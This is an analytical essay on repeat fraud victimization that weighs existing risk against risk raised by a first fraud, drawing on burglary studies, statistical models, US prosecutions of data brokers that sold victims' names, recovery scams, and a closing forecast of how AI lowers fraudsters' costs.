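The boost in this example lasts exactly a year, but real boosts fade gradually, so criminologists look at how quickly the risk falls after a crime. However, a fall alone doesn't prove a boost. At the flag bank, victims' risk is 23% in the first year after the fraud, 21% in the second year for those not defrauded again in the first, and 19% in the third year for those not defrauded again in the first two. The risk falls even though no individual customer's risk changes. High-risk customers tend to be defrauded again sooner, so low-risk customers make up a growing share of those who haven't had a second fraud.

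Quick repeats don't prove that the first crime raised the risk of another. Johnson (2008), in *Repeat burglary victimisation*, notes that when burglaries of a home happen by chance, the average time between them is inversely proportional to their number. A home with many burglaries will have them close together even if none led to the next.

A fall in risk too steep for this sorting to explain favors a boost. In the Saskatoon burglary records, the risk fell from more than twelvefold in the first month to less than twofold by the sixth. For sorting alone to produce that drop, burglars would have had to return within about five months to more than 90% of the homes responsible for the extra risk, which is hard to believe of ordinary houses.

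The early and late parts of the time course may have different causes. In *Repeat Personal Victimization*, Tseloni and Pease (2004) studied crimes against the person in the 1994 US National Crime Victimization Survey. They concluded that crimes coming shortly after an earlier one were probably linked to it, while later ones were associated with characteristics of the person, household and lifestyle. On this reading, the steep early part is mostly boost and the long tail is mostly flag.

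The time course is harder to interpret for fraud, because some flags are temporary and some boosts may last. *Personal Fraud*, Titus and Gover's review of research on fraud against individuals, lists events that make a fraudulent approach more likely, including a death in the family, retirement, moving house and major medical treatment. Someone widowed in March might lose money to two unconnected fraudsters by June and to nobody after that. The records would show a steep time course even though the first fraud did not cause the second. Conversely, if criminals keep using a victim's details for years, a true boost will hardly fade and will look like a lasting trait.

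### Allowing for differences between people

A more direct test is to measure how people differ and compare those who are alike. An analyst at the flag bank who knew each customer's group would find that past fraud no longer predicted future fraud, because past victims in the high-risk group have the same 30% risk as everyone else in it. If past victims still had a higher risk than similar customers, that would suggest a boost.

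Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization. 'Boosts' or 'Flags'?*, applied this test to three interview periods of the same American survey. They used personal and household traits, lifestyle and earlier victimization to model how many personal crimes each respondent suffered. They also gave each household its own term, which raises or lowers the expected number of crimes for everyone living there, to account for shared risks the survey didn't ask about.

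The measured traits explained part of the repetition. Crimes against members of the same household were moderately but persistently correlated, which suggested that unmeasured differences also contributed. After allowing for both, the researchers found that earlier victimization still predicted later victimization, and concluded that boost played some part.

The weakness of this method is that any difference in risk the other terms leave unexplained is counted as a boost. Suppose the flag bank finds a survey question that picks out 80% of its high-risk customers but also, wrongly, 20% of the low-risk ones. Among the customers it picks out, last year's victims have a 28% risk and the rest have 8%. An analyst who tried to control for risk with this question would still see past victims at more than three times the risk of apparently similar customers, and might report a boost that doesn't exist.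 The household term in Tseloni and Pease's model reduces this problem but can't remove it, because two people who share a house may differ in ways the survey missed.

The choice of statistical method can also change the answer. Crouchley and Davies (2001), in *A comparison of GEE and random effects models*, analyzed the same simple set of repeated interviews about depression with two methods, following what they took to be best practice for each. One method models the population average, and the other gives each person a hidden level of risk. The two methods led to quite different conclusions about how far one episode of depression leads to another.

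*Event Dependence and Heterogeneity in Duration Models* (Box-Steffensmeier, De Boef and Joyce, 2007) presents a model for dated events, designed to separate risk raised by earlier events from risk that was already there. It gives each person a hidden level of risk and also lets the time to the next event depend on how many events the person has already had. A bank with the date of every fraudulent payment could use it, but only customers with at least two such payments provide much information about hidden differences, so the estimates would have a wide margin of error at a bank with few repeat victims.

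### Simulating burglary with and without a boost

Johnson simulated burglaries under different assumed causes of repeat victimization and compared the results with police records. He used the 590,856 residential addresses in Merseyside and the 50,691 burglaries that police recorded there between April 1999 and March 2003. The simulation gave each home a risk and let burglaries happen at random according to those risks. In some versions, homes differed only in their lasting risk, while in others a burglary also raised the home's risk afterwards.

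Lasting differences alone could concentrate burglaries on a few homes about as much as in reality, but they couldn't reproduce the timing of repeat burglaries. Johnson scored each version of the simulation by adding up the squared differences between simulated and actual values, so a lower score means a better match. The best flag-only version, in which risk varied between small areas of about 125 households, scored 54,549. Adding differences in security features or housing type made the match worse, with scores of 111,098 and 192,702 respectively. The versions with a boost scored between 6,725 and 29,223, so even the worst had about half the error of the best flag-only version. In the best version, risk varied by area and the boost faded with time.

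*Exploring Theories of Victimization Using a Mathematical Model of Burglary* (Pitcher and Johnson, 2011) also found that models with a boost agreed well with published findings. This result and burglars' own accounts of returning to the same homes are good evidence that boosts occur in burglary.

Johnson's simulation is weaker evidence about the size of the two effects. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, object that telling one particular simulation from another does not mean that the two effects can be separated in general. The risks of Johnson's flag-only homes never changed, so the simulation counts against stable differences as the whole explanation but not against temporary ones, which are less likely in a house than in a person who has just been bereaved.

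### The self-exciting model

Reinhart and Greenhouse prefer to estimate both effects at once. Their model comes from the study of earthquakes, where each shock can set off aftershocks. For one person, the rate of fraud at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ (θ/ω) × e^(−(t − tᵢ)/ω)

The background rate, μ, is the rate of fraud the person would face with no earlier fraud, so flags belong in this term. The sum runs over the person's past frauds, at times tᵢ. Each one adds a boost that is largest right away and then fades. The parameter θ is the average number of further frauds that one fraud directly triggers, and ω sets how long the boost lasts.

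Suppose that μ is 0.02 frauds a month, θ is 0.5 and ω is two months. Just after a fraud, the rate jumps to 0.27 a month. It falls to 0.11 after two months and to 0.03 after six, almost back to normal. If a second fraud comes at two months, the chance under the model that the first one triggered it is 82%, because the boost makes up 0.092 of the total rate of 0.112. The second fraud then adds its own boost. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) explains that triggered events can trigger others, so each background event leads to a cluster with an average size of 1/(1 − θ), which is two frauds when θ is 0.5.

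Reinhart and Greenhouse fitted a version of this model to 2,892 burglaries that the Pittsburgh police recorded in a year. In their version, the boost also fades with distance, and the background rate depends on the features of each census block. When population density was the only feature, θ was 0.76 and the average cluster had 4.2 burglaries. They then fitted the model to the same burglaries with more features: whether anyone lived on the block, and the shares of young men, Black residents and owner-occupied homes. θ fell to 0.59, and the average cluster shrank to 2.4 burglaries.

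They suspect that 0.59 is still too high, because the model had no measure of poverty and its predictions drifted in a way that suggests missing features. The figure also measures how burglary spreads between nearby blocks, not how often the same home is burgled again, because the police released only the block where each burglary happened and the model leaves out triggering at exactly the same spot.

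One simulation generated crimes with a known boost, then hid one of the two risk factors from the model. On average, the model overestimated θ by 0.18 and the boost's duration by 70%. Unmeasured differences look like boost because people or places with a high hidden risk suffer repeated crimes, which the model can only explain as triggering one another.

The reverse mistake is to attribute triggered crimes to a feature of the place. In another simulation, Reinhart and Greenhouse gave the center of a map a feature that attracts crime and the ring around it a different feature with no effect. Some of the crimes in the center triggered others in the ring. An ordinary regression that ignored triggering wrongly estimated that the ring's feature raised crime.

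In fraud, the number of unsolicited calls a person gets could mislead an analyst in the same way. If criminals pass on a victim's number, the calls will increase after the first fraud. An analyst who asked about calls only once, after several frauds, would find that repeat victims get many calls and could mistake this for a lasting trait.

Missing records bias the estimated boost downward, while missing traits bias it upward. A model fitted to crimes in a mapped area leaves out crimes just outside it, along with their links to crimes inside. In simulations where the true θ was 0.5, the estimate was 0.34 when the researchers ignored this problem and 0.47 when they corrected for it. A bank has the same problem because it has records only for its own accounts. If a fraud at one bank leads to a second at another, each bank records a single fraud and underestimates the boost. A bank that knows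 little about its customers' lives and sees only some of their accounts will therefore make two errors in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### What studies of fraud victims found

Nobody seems to have run these tests on fraud as thoroughly as researchers have on burglary. Titus and Gover say they can cite no data directly on the question, though they judge that flag and boost both contribute. The boost is obvious in the extreme case where one lost or stolen card leads to repeated fraud. Titus and Gover describe a survey of 200 Barclaycard customers whose cards had been lost or stolen. When criminals used a card, they made an average of 12 fraudulent transactions with it.

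For frauds that need the victim's cooperation, the evidence comes from a telephone survey that asked 1,246 American adults about 21 types of fraud. Of those whom fraudsters had approached in the previous year, 48% had fallen victim at least once. No demographic trait, including age, predicted whether an attempt would succeed. Whether a fraudster made an attempt at all mattered most. If that is right, much of what looks like personal weakness is exposure, which depends on the fraudsters' choices as much as on the victims'.

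A first fraud might even make people safer. In the same survey, attempts were less likely to succeed against people who had already heard of that type of fraud, and victims may learn about it by being defrauded. In another study, victims of a fraudulent oil and gas investment said the experience was enough to protect them.

Such learning could occur without showing up in the repeat rate. Suppose each fraud at the flag bank cuts the victim's future risk by a third. Past victims would still have a 16% risk, five times that of customers who had no fraud, so a manager could conclude that fraud makes people more vulnerable even though it lowered the victims' risk. However, Titus and Gover doubt that learning is common, because con artists value the names of past victims.

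*It happened again* (Snyder and Golladay, 2024) looked for flag and boost effects in the US Supplemental Fraud Survey by comparing people who had suffered one financial fraud with those who had suffered several, either of the same type or of different types. It found some support for the boost explanation and less for the flag explanation. Repeat victimization was less likely among people who had told a family member about the fraud or had higher incomes, and more likely among those who identified as victims or had lost more money in total.

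Two features of this comparison bias it towards boost. People defrauded several times tend to lose more in total, so a larger loss may be a result of the repeats rather than a cause. And because everyone in the comparison was already a victim, traits that help make someone a victim will show up only weakly. At the flag bank, high-risk customers are 10% of all customers but 77% of the victims, so victims differ from one another much less than customers do. The survey also had too few repeat victims to detect small effects. Snyder and Golladay have evidence that something about the first fraud and its aftermath matters, but they can't show that lasting traits matter less.

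The evidence that a first fraud reveals existing risk comes mostly from *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024). They surveyed households whose mail to suspected fraudsters the Postal Inspection Service had intercepted, and analyzed the answers of 823 people aged 60 or over. Respondents reported how often they had lost money to each of five types of fraud in the past year, and the average was 7.6 times.

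Respondents who had bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards in the past month reported 50% more frauds than those who had bought neither. The number of frauds reported was 46% higher for each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale, and 44% higher for each additional point on a four-point scale of habits such as entering sweepstakes and answering calls from unknown numbers. Respondents who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more frauds than those who thought they could. The number did not vary with age, living with others, or how often respondents saw friends and family.

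Loneliness and shortage of money look like flags, but the survey asked about everything at once, so it can't show whether they came before the fraud. Someone may be unable to find $2,000 because they have sent checks to fraudsters for years. Fraud could also cause loneliness, if relatives become angry or the victim hides what happened. Playing the lottery and entering sweepstakes seem more likely to be lasting traits, although a fraudulent prize letter might encourage either habit. All the factors together explained 23% of the variation in how often people lost money, so much of the rest could come from unmeasured traits, boosts or both.

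The survey also lacked a comparison group of people who had never answered a fraudulent letter. More than a third of respondents reported no fraud in the past year, although someone at their address had mailed a suspected fraudster. The researchers had addresses but no names, so some of these respondents may have lived with the victim. Others may have forgotten the fraud or been unwilling to report it.

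Snyder and Golladay's result on families fits poorly with DeLiema and colleagues' finding that having company offers no protection. Both could be true if having relatives around does little, but telling one of them about a particular fraud prompts help. This would fit a boost, since the help acts on the consequences of one event. But people who can tell their family about a fraud may have had better relationships to begin with, which would fit a flag.

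*Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021), which the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the US brokerage industry's regulator, produced with AARP, starts by proposing a flag explanation, that people become chronic victims because circumstances such as isolation, bereavement, money worries or cognitive decline make them chronically susceptible. Its interviews also describe a boost, in which the fraud itself makes the victim more vulnerable. The fraud gives a lonely person temporary fulfillment, and its exposure brings despair that leaves the person more vulnerable than before. One woman said that the longer her husband's sweepstakes fraud went on, the more committed he became to proving his family wrong.

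This is a believable account of how a lasting vulnerability and a harmful event could reinforce each other. It rests on eight interviews with victims or their relatives and friends, plus expert interviews and workshops, and has no comparison group of one-time victims. It can help researchers decide what to measure, but not estimate how common the pattern is.

A panel study could settle much of this question. Researchers would ask a large group about loneliness, savings and habits every year, starting before any fraud, and record who loses money to fraud. If loneliness before the first fraud predicted repeats as well as loneliness measured afterwards, that would favor the flag explanation, in which the first fraud reveals an existing risk. If loneliness rose after the first fraud and the rise predicted the second, that would favor the boost explanation, in which the first fraud raises the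 risk.

### Why payment records don't settle it

Two patterns in the seized mail-fraud files look like signs that a first fraud raised the risk of another. The chance of paying again rose with each payment, and the average gap between payments fell from 201 days to 20. The National Institute of Justice describes the shrinking gaps as an acceleration.

A flag-only model can reproduce the rising chance of paying again, even though it assumes that each victim's own chance never changes. The model spreads these chances over the victims in a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With the curve's two parameters set at 1.2 and 0.75, the model's results are close to the actual figures.

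| Payments so far | Actual chance of paying again | Chance if no victim ever changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 76% | 75% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 84% | 85% |

The same curve implies that 18% of victims would reach an eleventh payment and 11% a twenty-first, and the actual figures were 17% and 9%. The rising percentages are therefore no evidence for a boost, though the fit doesn't prove that victims never changed, because a model with a boost could fit just as well.

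The shrinking gaps have a similar explanation. If 90 of 100 victims pay every 220 days and the other ten pay every 20 days, the average gap between first and second payments is 200 days. The slower payers would need 12 years to reach a twenty-first payment, and most would have died, moved or stopped hearing from the fraudster by then. The other ten get there in 13 months. If only those ten remain at the twenty-first payment, the average gap is 20 days, even though no one has sped up.

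Researchers could check this because the files link each person's payments. For people who paid more than 20 times, they could compare the first gap between payments with the twentieth. Sorting explains the pattern if these people were already paying every few weeks at the start, but if their gaps began at several months and then shortened, something changed for them.

Payments might also become more frequent because fraudsters write more often to people who pay. If someone answers one letter in five and the fraudster doubles the number of letters, that person will pay twice as often without being any easier to persuade. This would still be a boost, since the earlier payments caused the extra letters. Distinguishing it from a change in the victim requires a record of the letters sent, which the seized files lack.

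### When one fraudster's success helps another

In burglary research, evidence that the same offender came back supports a boost, meaning that the first crime raised the risk of another. Besides police records of solved cases, Pease uses the 1992 British Crime Survey, which asked victims of repeated crimes whether the incidents were very similar and probably the work of the same people. About 75% of repeats seemed to be. If different burglars independently hit the same house, the natural explanation is a flag, meaning that the house already had features that attracted each of them.

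This reasoning may fail for fraud. Titus and Gover report that con artists typically put victims' names on lists that they exchange and sell, and that past victims are much more likely to be approached again, for the same kind of fraud and for others. This suggests, though they do not test it, that paying one fraudster raises the victim's risk of losing money to others who have never dealt with the victim. A shared list could spread the boost to many more offenders at once than a burglar's tip does.

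If the inference is right, a second fraud by a different offender isn't evidence that the victim was already at higher risk, and arresting the first fraudster won't end the raised risk. The risk may not fade smoothly either. It could jump whenever someone new gets the victim's record, perhaps a year after the payment. A bank would then see scattered frauds by unconnected offenders, as it would if the victim had a lasting personal weakness. In the self-exciting model, the sum of past events would have to include payments to every fraudster who shares the record, including payments through other banks.

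Decoys offer a cleaner test than any survey. DeLiema and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used automated messages to engage online fraudsters, who preferred a persona written as an older widow to younger ones. Investigators working with the police could create pairs of identical personas, have one of each pair make a single small payment, and count the approaches each gets from unrelated fraudsters over the next two years. Neither persona has a bereavement or a taste for lotteries, so only the payment could explain a difference between them. If the personas that paid got no more approaches than the others, the inference that a first fraud raises the risk would be wrong for that type of fraud. If they got many more, researchers would still need to find out how often real victims respond to the extra approaches before they could say how much money those victims lose as a result.

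## Tracing how victims' details pass between criminals

A fraudster who has a record of someone's payment can use it to ask that person for more money, hand it to a colleague, sell it, or supply it to a company that looks for similar people. Court records and leaked files document all of these uses. The evidence is best for American mail fraud, because the Justice Department has prosecuted both the people who sent the letters and the companies that supplied names and addresses.

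Many repeat payments happen without criminals trading victims' names. Most victims in the seized mail-fraud databases paid only one of the four enterprises, and many of them paid it repeatedly. Shutting that enterprise down should have ended those payments, unless someone else had a copy of the customer file.

### Brokers who sold victims' names

Catalog companies commonly look for new customers by paying to use other companies' mailing lists, and brokers arrange these deals for a commission. Macromark, a list broker based in New York and later Connecticut, did this from 2005 to 2016 for clients who mailed fake prize notices and psychic letters. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Macromark, Inc* (2020), the company found lists for these clients and also helped them sell their victims' names to other fraudulent mailers.

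Macromark's staff routinely asked for a copy of the letter a client was sending and kept it on file. According to prosecutors, the most effective list for a fraudulent letter was generally one of people who had paid in response to a similar letter, so the staff used the copies to recommend lists. A sweepstakes victim would therefore tend to get another fake sweepstakes letter next. This may help explain why most repeat reports in Correia's Welsh data involved the same broad type of fraud as the previous report, though victims' own habits could also explain it.

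Anyone who handled a deal could also tell from the letters what kind of business it was. In 2012, a list owner refused a Macromark executive's request after hearing from a man whose wife had Alzheimer's disease and believed she had won. Macromark continued for four more years. It pleaded guilty in September 2020 and admitted that its lists had caused losses of at least $9.5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

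Closing one broker did not cut off the supply of names. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Norman Newman* (2020) charges a Macromark senior vice president with brokering exchanges of mailing lists between fraudulent clients. When another broker shut down in 2014 to avoid federal investigators, Newman offered his services to one of its customers. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2021. The department's *List Broker Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* reports that he had also sent clearly fraudulent letters to companies that ran cooperative databases, and that the companies then supplied data for the mailings.

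### Predicting who would answer a fraudulent letter

Companies pool their customer records in cooperative databases so that each can find new customers. Epsilon and KBM, two operators of such databases, sold names to mail fraudsters for years. Each held data on about 100 million American households, most of the country's total.

Epsilon's clients generally had to pay and share information about their existing customers. Epsilon's software analyzed a client's sales records together with those of other clients, mostly in the same industry, to find people likely to respond to the client's letters. Epsilon then sold the client those people's names and addresses. This look-alike targeting tailored the choice of recipients years before generative AI, though the letters were still mass-produced.

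Epsilon had a small unit for companies that sold by mail, and dozens of its clients were fraudsters. Employees called these clients "opportunistic" and the people who answered their letters "opportunity seekers". Because Epsilon used data from the same industry, the names it sold to one fraudster came partly from the customer files of others, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Epsilon Data Management, LLC* (2021). The rest came from legitimate businesses, nonprofits and charities, some with many elderly customers. Someone who had never answered a fraudulent letter could therefore start to receive them after giving to a charity.

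Epsilon also received data from the fraudsters, which prosecutors say improved its ability to find customers for legitimate clients. The unit brought in only about 1% of Epsilon's revenue, so the value of its clients' data to the rest of the business may have been another reason to keep it going. In the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021), prosecutors describe the same exchange of data at KBM. After reading a sample letter promising $45,000, a KBM manager asked colleagues who responds to such things, then added, "Obviously we have those people."

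In principle, a victim list leads to repeats and a predictive model to near repeats, but the two overlap because a model trained on earlier fraud payments would tend to pick out the people who made them. A defender who finds that two fraudsters share many victims can't conclude that one sold the other a list, since both may have bought names from the same database.

Epsilon sold fraudsters data on more than 30 million people between 2008 and 2017. Most of them may never have paid anything, but the number of victims is known for one client. It bought nearly 100 lists and used the data to take more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people, according to the Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. The average loss was about $109. More than 12,000 of these victims, or about 5.5%, lost money to this client more than 20 times.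 The share was 9% among victims in the seized databases, who may have paid several enterprises. The repeat payments appeared in Epsilon's own data, so the company could have identified the chronic victims.

It is harder to say how many of these victims the software found. The charging documents give no response rates for either modeled or ordinary lists, and a fraudster without Epsilon's help could have bought a list from a broker like Macromark. A fair test would compare payments from two mailings of the same letter, one to a modeled list and one to an ordinary one. Companies keep such figures for legitimate mailings, and investigators who seize a mailer's records could look for them there.

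### What happened to the names after a fraudster was stopped

One of Epsilon's clients sent letters from a supposed world-renowned psychic. In November 2014, a federal court ordered the business to stop committing mail fraud. In October 2015, an Epsilon employee offered a prospective client names modeled from the psychic's victim list, and mentioned that the psychic business "got popped". In February 2016, 15 months after the court order, employees used the same data in a model for other fraudulent clients.

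This is some evidence for the earlier inference that a record of someone who has paid stays useful to criminals much longer than a stolen card. Fifteen months is a minimum, because the documents show when employees used the data, not when it stopped being useful. A police force that shuts down a fraud should assume that copies of the fraud's customer file survive, and that the victims may need protection for more than a year.

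Counts of the people affected also varied in this case. Prosecutors wrote in 2021 that Epsilon had supplied this client with information on hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Robert Reger and David Lytle* (2022), an indictment of two Epsilon managers, gives the figure as more than two million.

KBM supplied a psychic mailer with more than 350,000 names until a court stopped the mailer, also in November 2014. A few months later, KBM employees signed up a similar client. The two companies' psychic clients were probably the same business. The date also fits the Maria Duval letters, whose records in the seized databases end in 2014. If all of these are the same operation, the largest of the four seized databases had been supplying data to at least one of the commercial models, which could explain some of the overlap among the four. The charging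 documents don't name the clients, so an investigator would have to confirm this from the companies' records.

The indictment of the two managers lets readers follow a few victims from the data to the payments. In June 2016, an Epsilon employee emailed a link to data for a mailing at the end of the month. The data included three people whom prosecutors call N.F., R.H. and L.M. Between early August and early September, people with those initials mailed six checks for $20 to $30 each. R.H. mailed four of them, the first numbered 1030 and the last 1068. If all four came from one checkbook, R.H. wrote nearly 40 checks in five weeks, though some may have paid ordinary bills.

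The sequence doesn't prove that the June data led to the checks, because the indictment doesn't identify the mailer who received each one, and R.H. may have been answering such letters for years. But the sequence does show the kind of evidence an investigator needs, which is dated records of both the data transfer and the payments. R.H.'s bank would have seen the checks but not the email.

Epsilon agreed in 2021 to pay $150 million. KBM agreed to pay $33.5 million to victims and an $8.5 million criminal penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*. Both companies entered deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets certain terms. A jury convicted the two managers in 2024, and the judge sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four. Both managers asked an appeals court in January 2026 to overturn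 their convictions. Konieczny (2026), in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*, reports that the judges questioned the conspiracy case against Epsilon's former business manager.

### Call centers and online markets

In telephone investment fraud, a victim's record often moves between employees of the same business. The best documentation is *Scam Empire*, a leak of internal files from two groups of call centers, published in March 2025 by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, Swedish public television and other news organizations. More than 32,000 people had paid the two groups at least $275 million, or about $8,600 each, compared with $251 in the seized mail-fraud files.

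The call centers kept victims' details in customer-management software, much as the mail fraudsters did. In this type of fraud, one team persuades people to make a small first deposit, and a second team, which the industry calls "retention", asks for more. The second caller can read what the first one learned. The victim may think a new adviser is taking an interest, and a bank may see payments to several unrelated accounts. A researcher who counted only the overlap between businesses would miss these transfers.

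Criminals also sell data in online markets. In 2024, the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic reported that merchants on Huione Guarantee, a marketplace that operated through the messaging app Telegram, offered data, technology and money laundering to scam operators in Southeast Asia, and that their transactions totaled at least $11 billion. That figure covers everything sold, so it doesn't show how much was spent on data, or on past victims' data in particular. An advertisement for a victim list is weak evidence, because the seller may have invented the names or sold an old file many times. Test purchases by police would show what buyers get.

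### Recovery scams

A recovery scam offers earlier victims help in getting their money back, in exchange for a fee or personal data. It is the clearest example of the boost effect in fraud, because the offer makes sense only to someone who has already lost money.

Some recovery scammers pose as lawyers. In June 2024, the FBI warned that fake law firms were approaching victims of cryptocurrency fraud. Victims reported losing more than $9.9 million to these firms in the year to February 2024. Other scammers pose as officials. In April 2025, the FBI warned about people impersonating its own Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud, after receiving more than 100 reports in about 15 months. These figures are minimums, because they cover only particular versions of the scam and only victims who reported it, and victims who still expect their money to arrive have no reason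 to report anything.

Recovery scammers don't always need a victim list, because people who join online groups for fraud victims identify themselves as having lost money. In one version that the FBI described in 2025, a scammer joined such groups under a woman's name, claimed to have recovered her own losses with an official's help, and referred members to the supposed official. Another FBI notice, from August 2025, lists as a warning sign a supposed lawyer who knows the exact amounts and dates of the victim's earlier transfers. The original fraudsters would have those details, so such a call suggests that they have returned under another name or passed on their records. A leak from a bank or the police is also possible, but less likely if the victims used many different banks.

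Real compensation programs make these offers more believable. The two data companies' settlements set aside $161 million for victims. The Department of Justice's *Consumer Data Victim Compensation* explains that up to one million people may receive payments, and that a private company contacts them by mail. By September 2024, more than 200,000 victims of schemes that used Epsilon's data had received $122 million, about $600 each. To someone who lost money answering fake prize notices for years, a letter from an unfamiliar company about money owed will look much the same.

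The clearest difference between genuine and fraudulent recovery services is the upfront fee. Government compensation programs don't charge victims, and American telemarketing rules bar recovery services from taking payment until seven business days after the customer has the money. A bank that knows a customer has recently lost money to fraud could therefore pause any payment to a supposed recovery firm and ask who suggested it. That question may protect the customer better than a general warning, but only a trial could show this.

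### How common trading is

The seized mail-fraud databases offer the best figures on how many victims different fraudsters share, but they can't show how many names passed from one fraudster to another. About 10% of the victims, or 138,000 people, paid both a psychic enterprise and a sweepstakes or lottery enterprise. Langton and colleagues found that these people paid 31 times on average, and they describe repeat victimization across the two types as not very common.

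Roughly one million people in the files paid a psychic enterprise, and roughly half a million paid a sweepstakes enterprise. If these groups were random samples of the 250 million adults in the United States, about 2,000 people would be in both. The actual number is about 70 times as large.

Trading in names could explain this overlap, but so could some people being more likely than others to respond. The Postal Inspection Service estimates that 7.5 million American adults have mailed a payment in response to mass-marketing fraud. Two random samples of these sizes from that group would share about 70,000 people, half the actual overlap. If only about 3.8 million people were open to such letters, the samples would share all 138,000, even if no fraudster had ever sold a name. Nobody knows the true size of the group, so the overlap alone can't separate the two explanations, which is the same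 difficulty as telling flag from boost.

About 10% of victims paid both types of fraud, and about 9% paid two enterprises of the same type and none of the other. By chance, the first group would be about twice as large as the second. The near-equal split fits Macromark's practice of matching lists to similar letters, but it would also fit victims who believe in psychics and throw away prize notices.

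The fact that 81% of victims paid only one enterprise doesn't show that trading was rare, either, because the databases record people who paid, and a name can be traded without leading to a payment. If one enterprise sold its entire list to another and 10% of the people on it paid the buyer, every name would have been traded, but 90% of the people would still appear in only one database.

The four enterprises are also a small part of the market, with 1.38 million victims, or about 18% of the 7.5 million in the Postal Inspection Service's estimate. If an enterprise sold someone's name to a fifth fraudster, the seized files wouldn't show any resulting payments. The analysis also can't show sales of names across borders, because the researchers removed 30.5 million foreign transactions, nearly all of them from one of the two sweepstakes enterprises.

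Later payments also suggest that criminals keep using victims' names. About 70% of the addresses on envelopes inspectors later intercepted were already in the seized databases, although all four enterprises had closed by 2018. Those databases cover only about one American household in a hundred, so new fraudsters had somehow reached many of the same people. But frequent payers are the most likely to appear in both sources, and two later batches of envelopes matched the old databases at a substantially different rate, so the 70% is not a reliable estimate for mail-fraud victims in general.

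### Telling a traded list from a coincidence

Two fraudsters may share victims for at least three reasons, each of which should leave different evidence for an investigator. One fraudster may have passed names to the other, both may have used data stolen from the same company, or the victims may be people who respond to many approaches from fraudsters.

| Evidence | Traded victim list | Common data leak | Shared susceptibility |
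|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the second fraudster contacts | Mainly people who paid the first | The leaked company's customers, whether or not they paid anyone | People who paid the first no more than similar people who didn't |
| When contacts rise | After the list changes hands | After the leak, for all its customers | No shared date |
| What the second fraudster knows | Amounts, dates and details of the first fraud | Only what the company held | Nothing specific to the first fraud |
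| Errors in names and addresses | Errors the first fraudster made | Errors in the company's file | No shared errors beyond the victim's own |

The first row requires records of contacts, such as call logs, mailing files and sent messages, because these show only whom the fraudster chose to target, while payments also depend on who gives in. Suppose a company loses the records of 10,000 customers, and 400 of them later pay the first fraudster. If a second fraudster works from the stolen records and calls 1,000 of these customers at random, about 40 of the calls should reach people who paid the first. If 300 do, the second fraudster almost certainly knew who had paid. This doesn't settle whether that knowledge came from a list or a model, because a model trained on the first fraudster's records would also tend to select people who paid.

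Payment dates can help show whether one fraudster passed a list of victims to another. A list contains only the people who had paid by the time it changed hands. Those people should get more contacts from the second fraudster, while people who paid the first fraudster a week later should see no rise until someone passes on a newer copy. A general weakness for prize letters wouldn't produce a sharp divide at one date. An investigator could look for that divide with the shuffling test that Johnson and colleagues used for burglary, to check whether the gap between the two groups is larger than it would be if the payment dates were shuffled.

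Researchers usually remove copied mistakes, which are among the best evidence that victims' details passed from one criminal to another. Standardizing names, as Langton and colleagues did, is right for counting victims, but investigators should also keep an untouched copy of the data. If the first fraudster's clerk typed "Jonhson" and the second fraudster writes to "Jonhson" at the same address, the spelling probably came from the first file. One such match means little, since the victim may have bad handwriting, but dozens would be hard to explain any other way. Finding the same typing errors in a company's leaked file would suggest that the details came from that leak.

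In the decoy experiment suggested earlier, investigators could also give each fraudster a slightly different spelling of the decoy's name. If an unrelated fraudster later used one of these spellings, investigators would know which fraudster the record came from and how long it took to move, but not how many people had copies in between.

Business records can reveal a purchased or inherited list even before anyone compares names. Epsilon employees noticed that one new sweepstakes client claimed more than 178,000 customers although its corporate name was less than 60 days old. The client may have been an older business under a new name, or it may have acquired the customers from an earlier business. Epsilon sold it data on about 29,000 more people. A payment processor could spot the same mismatch by comparing a business's age with the number of customers it claims.

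Nobody appears to have measured what share of all fraud victims have their details reach another criminal, how many copies of a record circulate, or how much of the raised risk of repeat victimization comes from that circulation. The prosecutions are a poor basis for an estimate, because the government chose cases in which it could prove that people had sold data, and most of the data concerned American mail fraud. A better starting point would be to randomly sample victims of several types of fraud, match each with a similar person who had not paid, log all unsolicited calls and messages to both for a year, and compare how often unrelated fraudsters contacted each. If victims of one type of fraud got no more of these contacts than their matches, trade in their details would probably not be an important cause of repeat victimization for that type.

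## Forecasting whom AI-enabled fraud will target

A fraudster who has a victim's details and cares only about money will use them when the chance that the victim pays, multiplied by the amount, exceeds the cost of the attempt. AI can affect all three, but it most clearly lowers the cost, because it can write the messages and hold the conversations that used to take up a person's time. Several forecasts about who will lose money and how often follow from that change alone.

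### When an approach pays

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 0.1% of strangers and 5% of people who have paid a fraudster before would pay $500 when approached. The average approach then brings in 50 cents from a stranger and $25 from a past payer. If an employee holds the conversation at a cost of $20, the fraudster makes an average of $5 on each past payer and loses $19.50 on each stranger. If AI holds it for 20 cents, the fraudster makes $24.80 on each past payer and 30 cents on each stranger, so both are worth approaching.

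The fraudster has details for 10,000 past payers and a million strangers.

| How the fraudster works | Payments from past payers | Payments from strangers | Repeat share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, past payers only | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| By machine, everyone once | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| By machine, past payers four times, strangers once | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |

Past payers are no safer in the second row than in the first. They still make 500 payments, and each still faces 50 times a stranger's risk. The repeat share falls only because strangers have started paying too. A bank that tracked only the repeat share might conclude that repeat victims had become a smaller problem.

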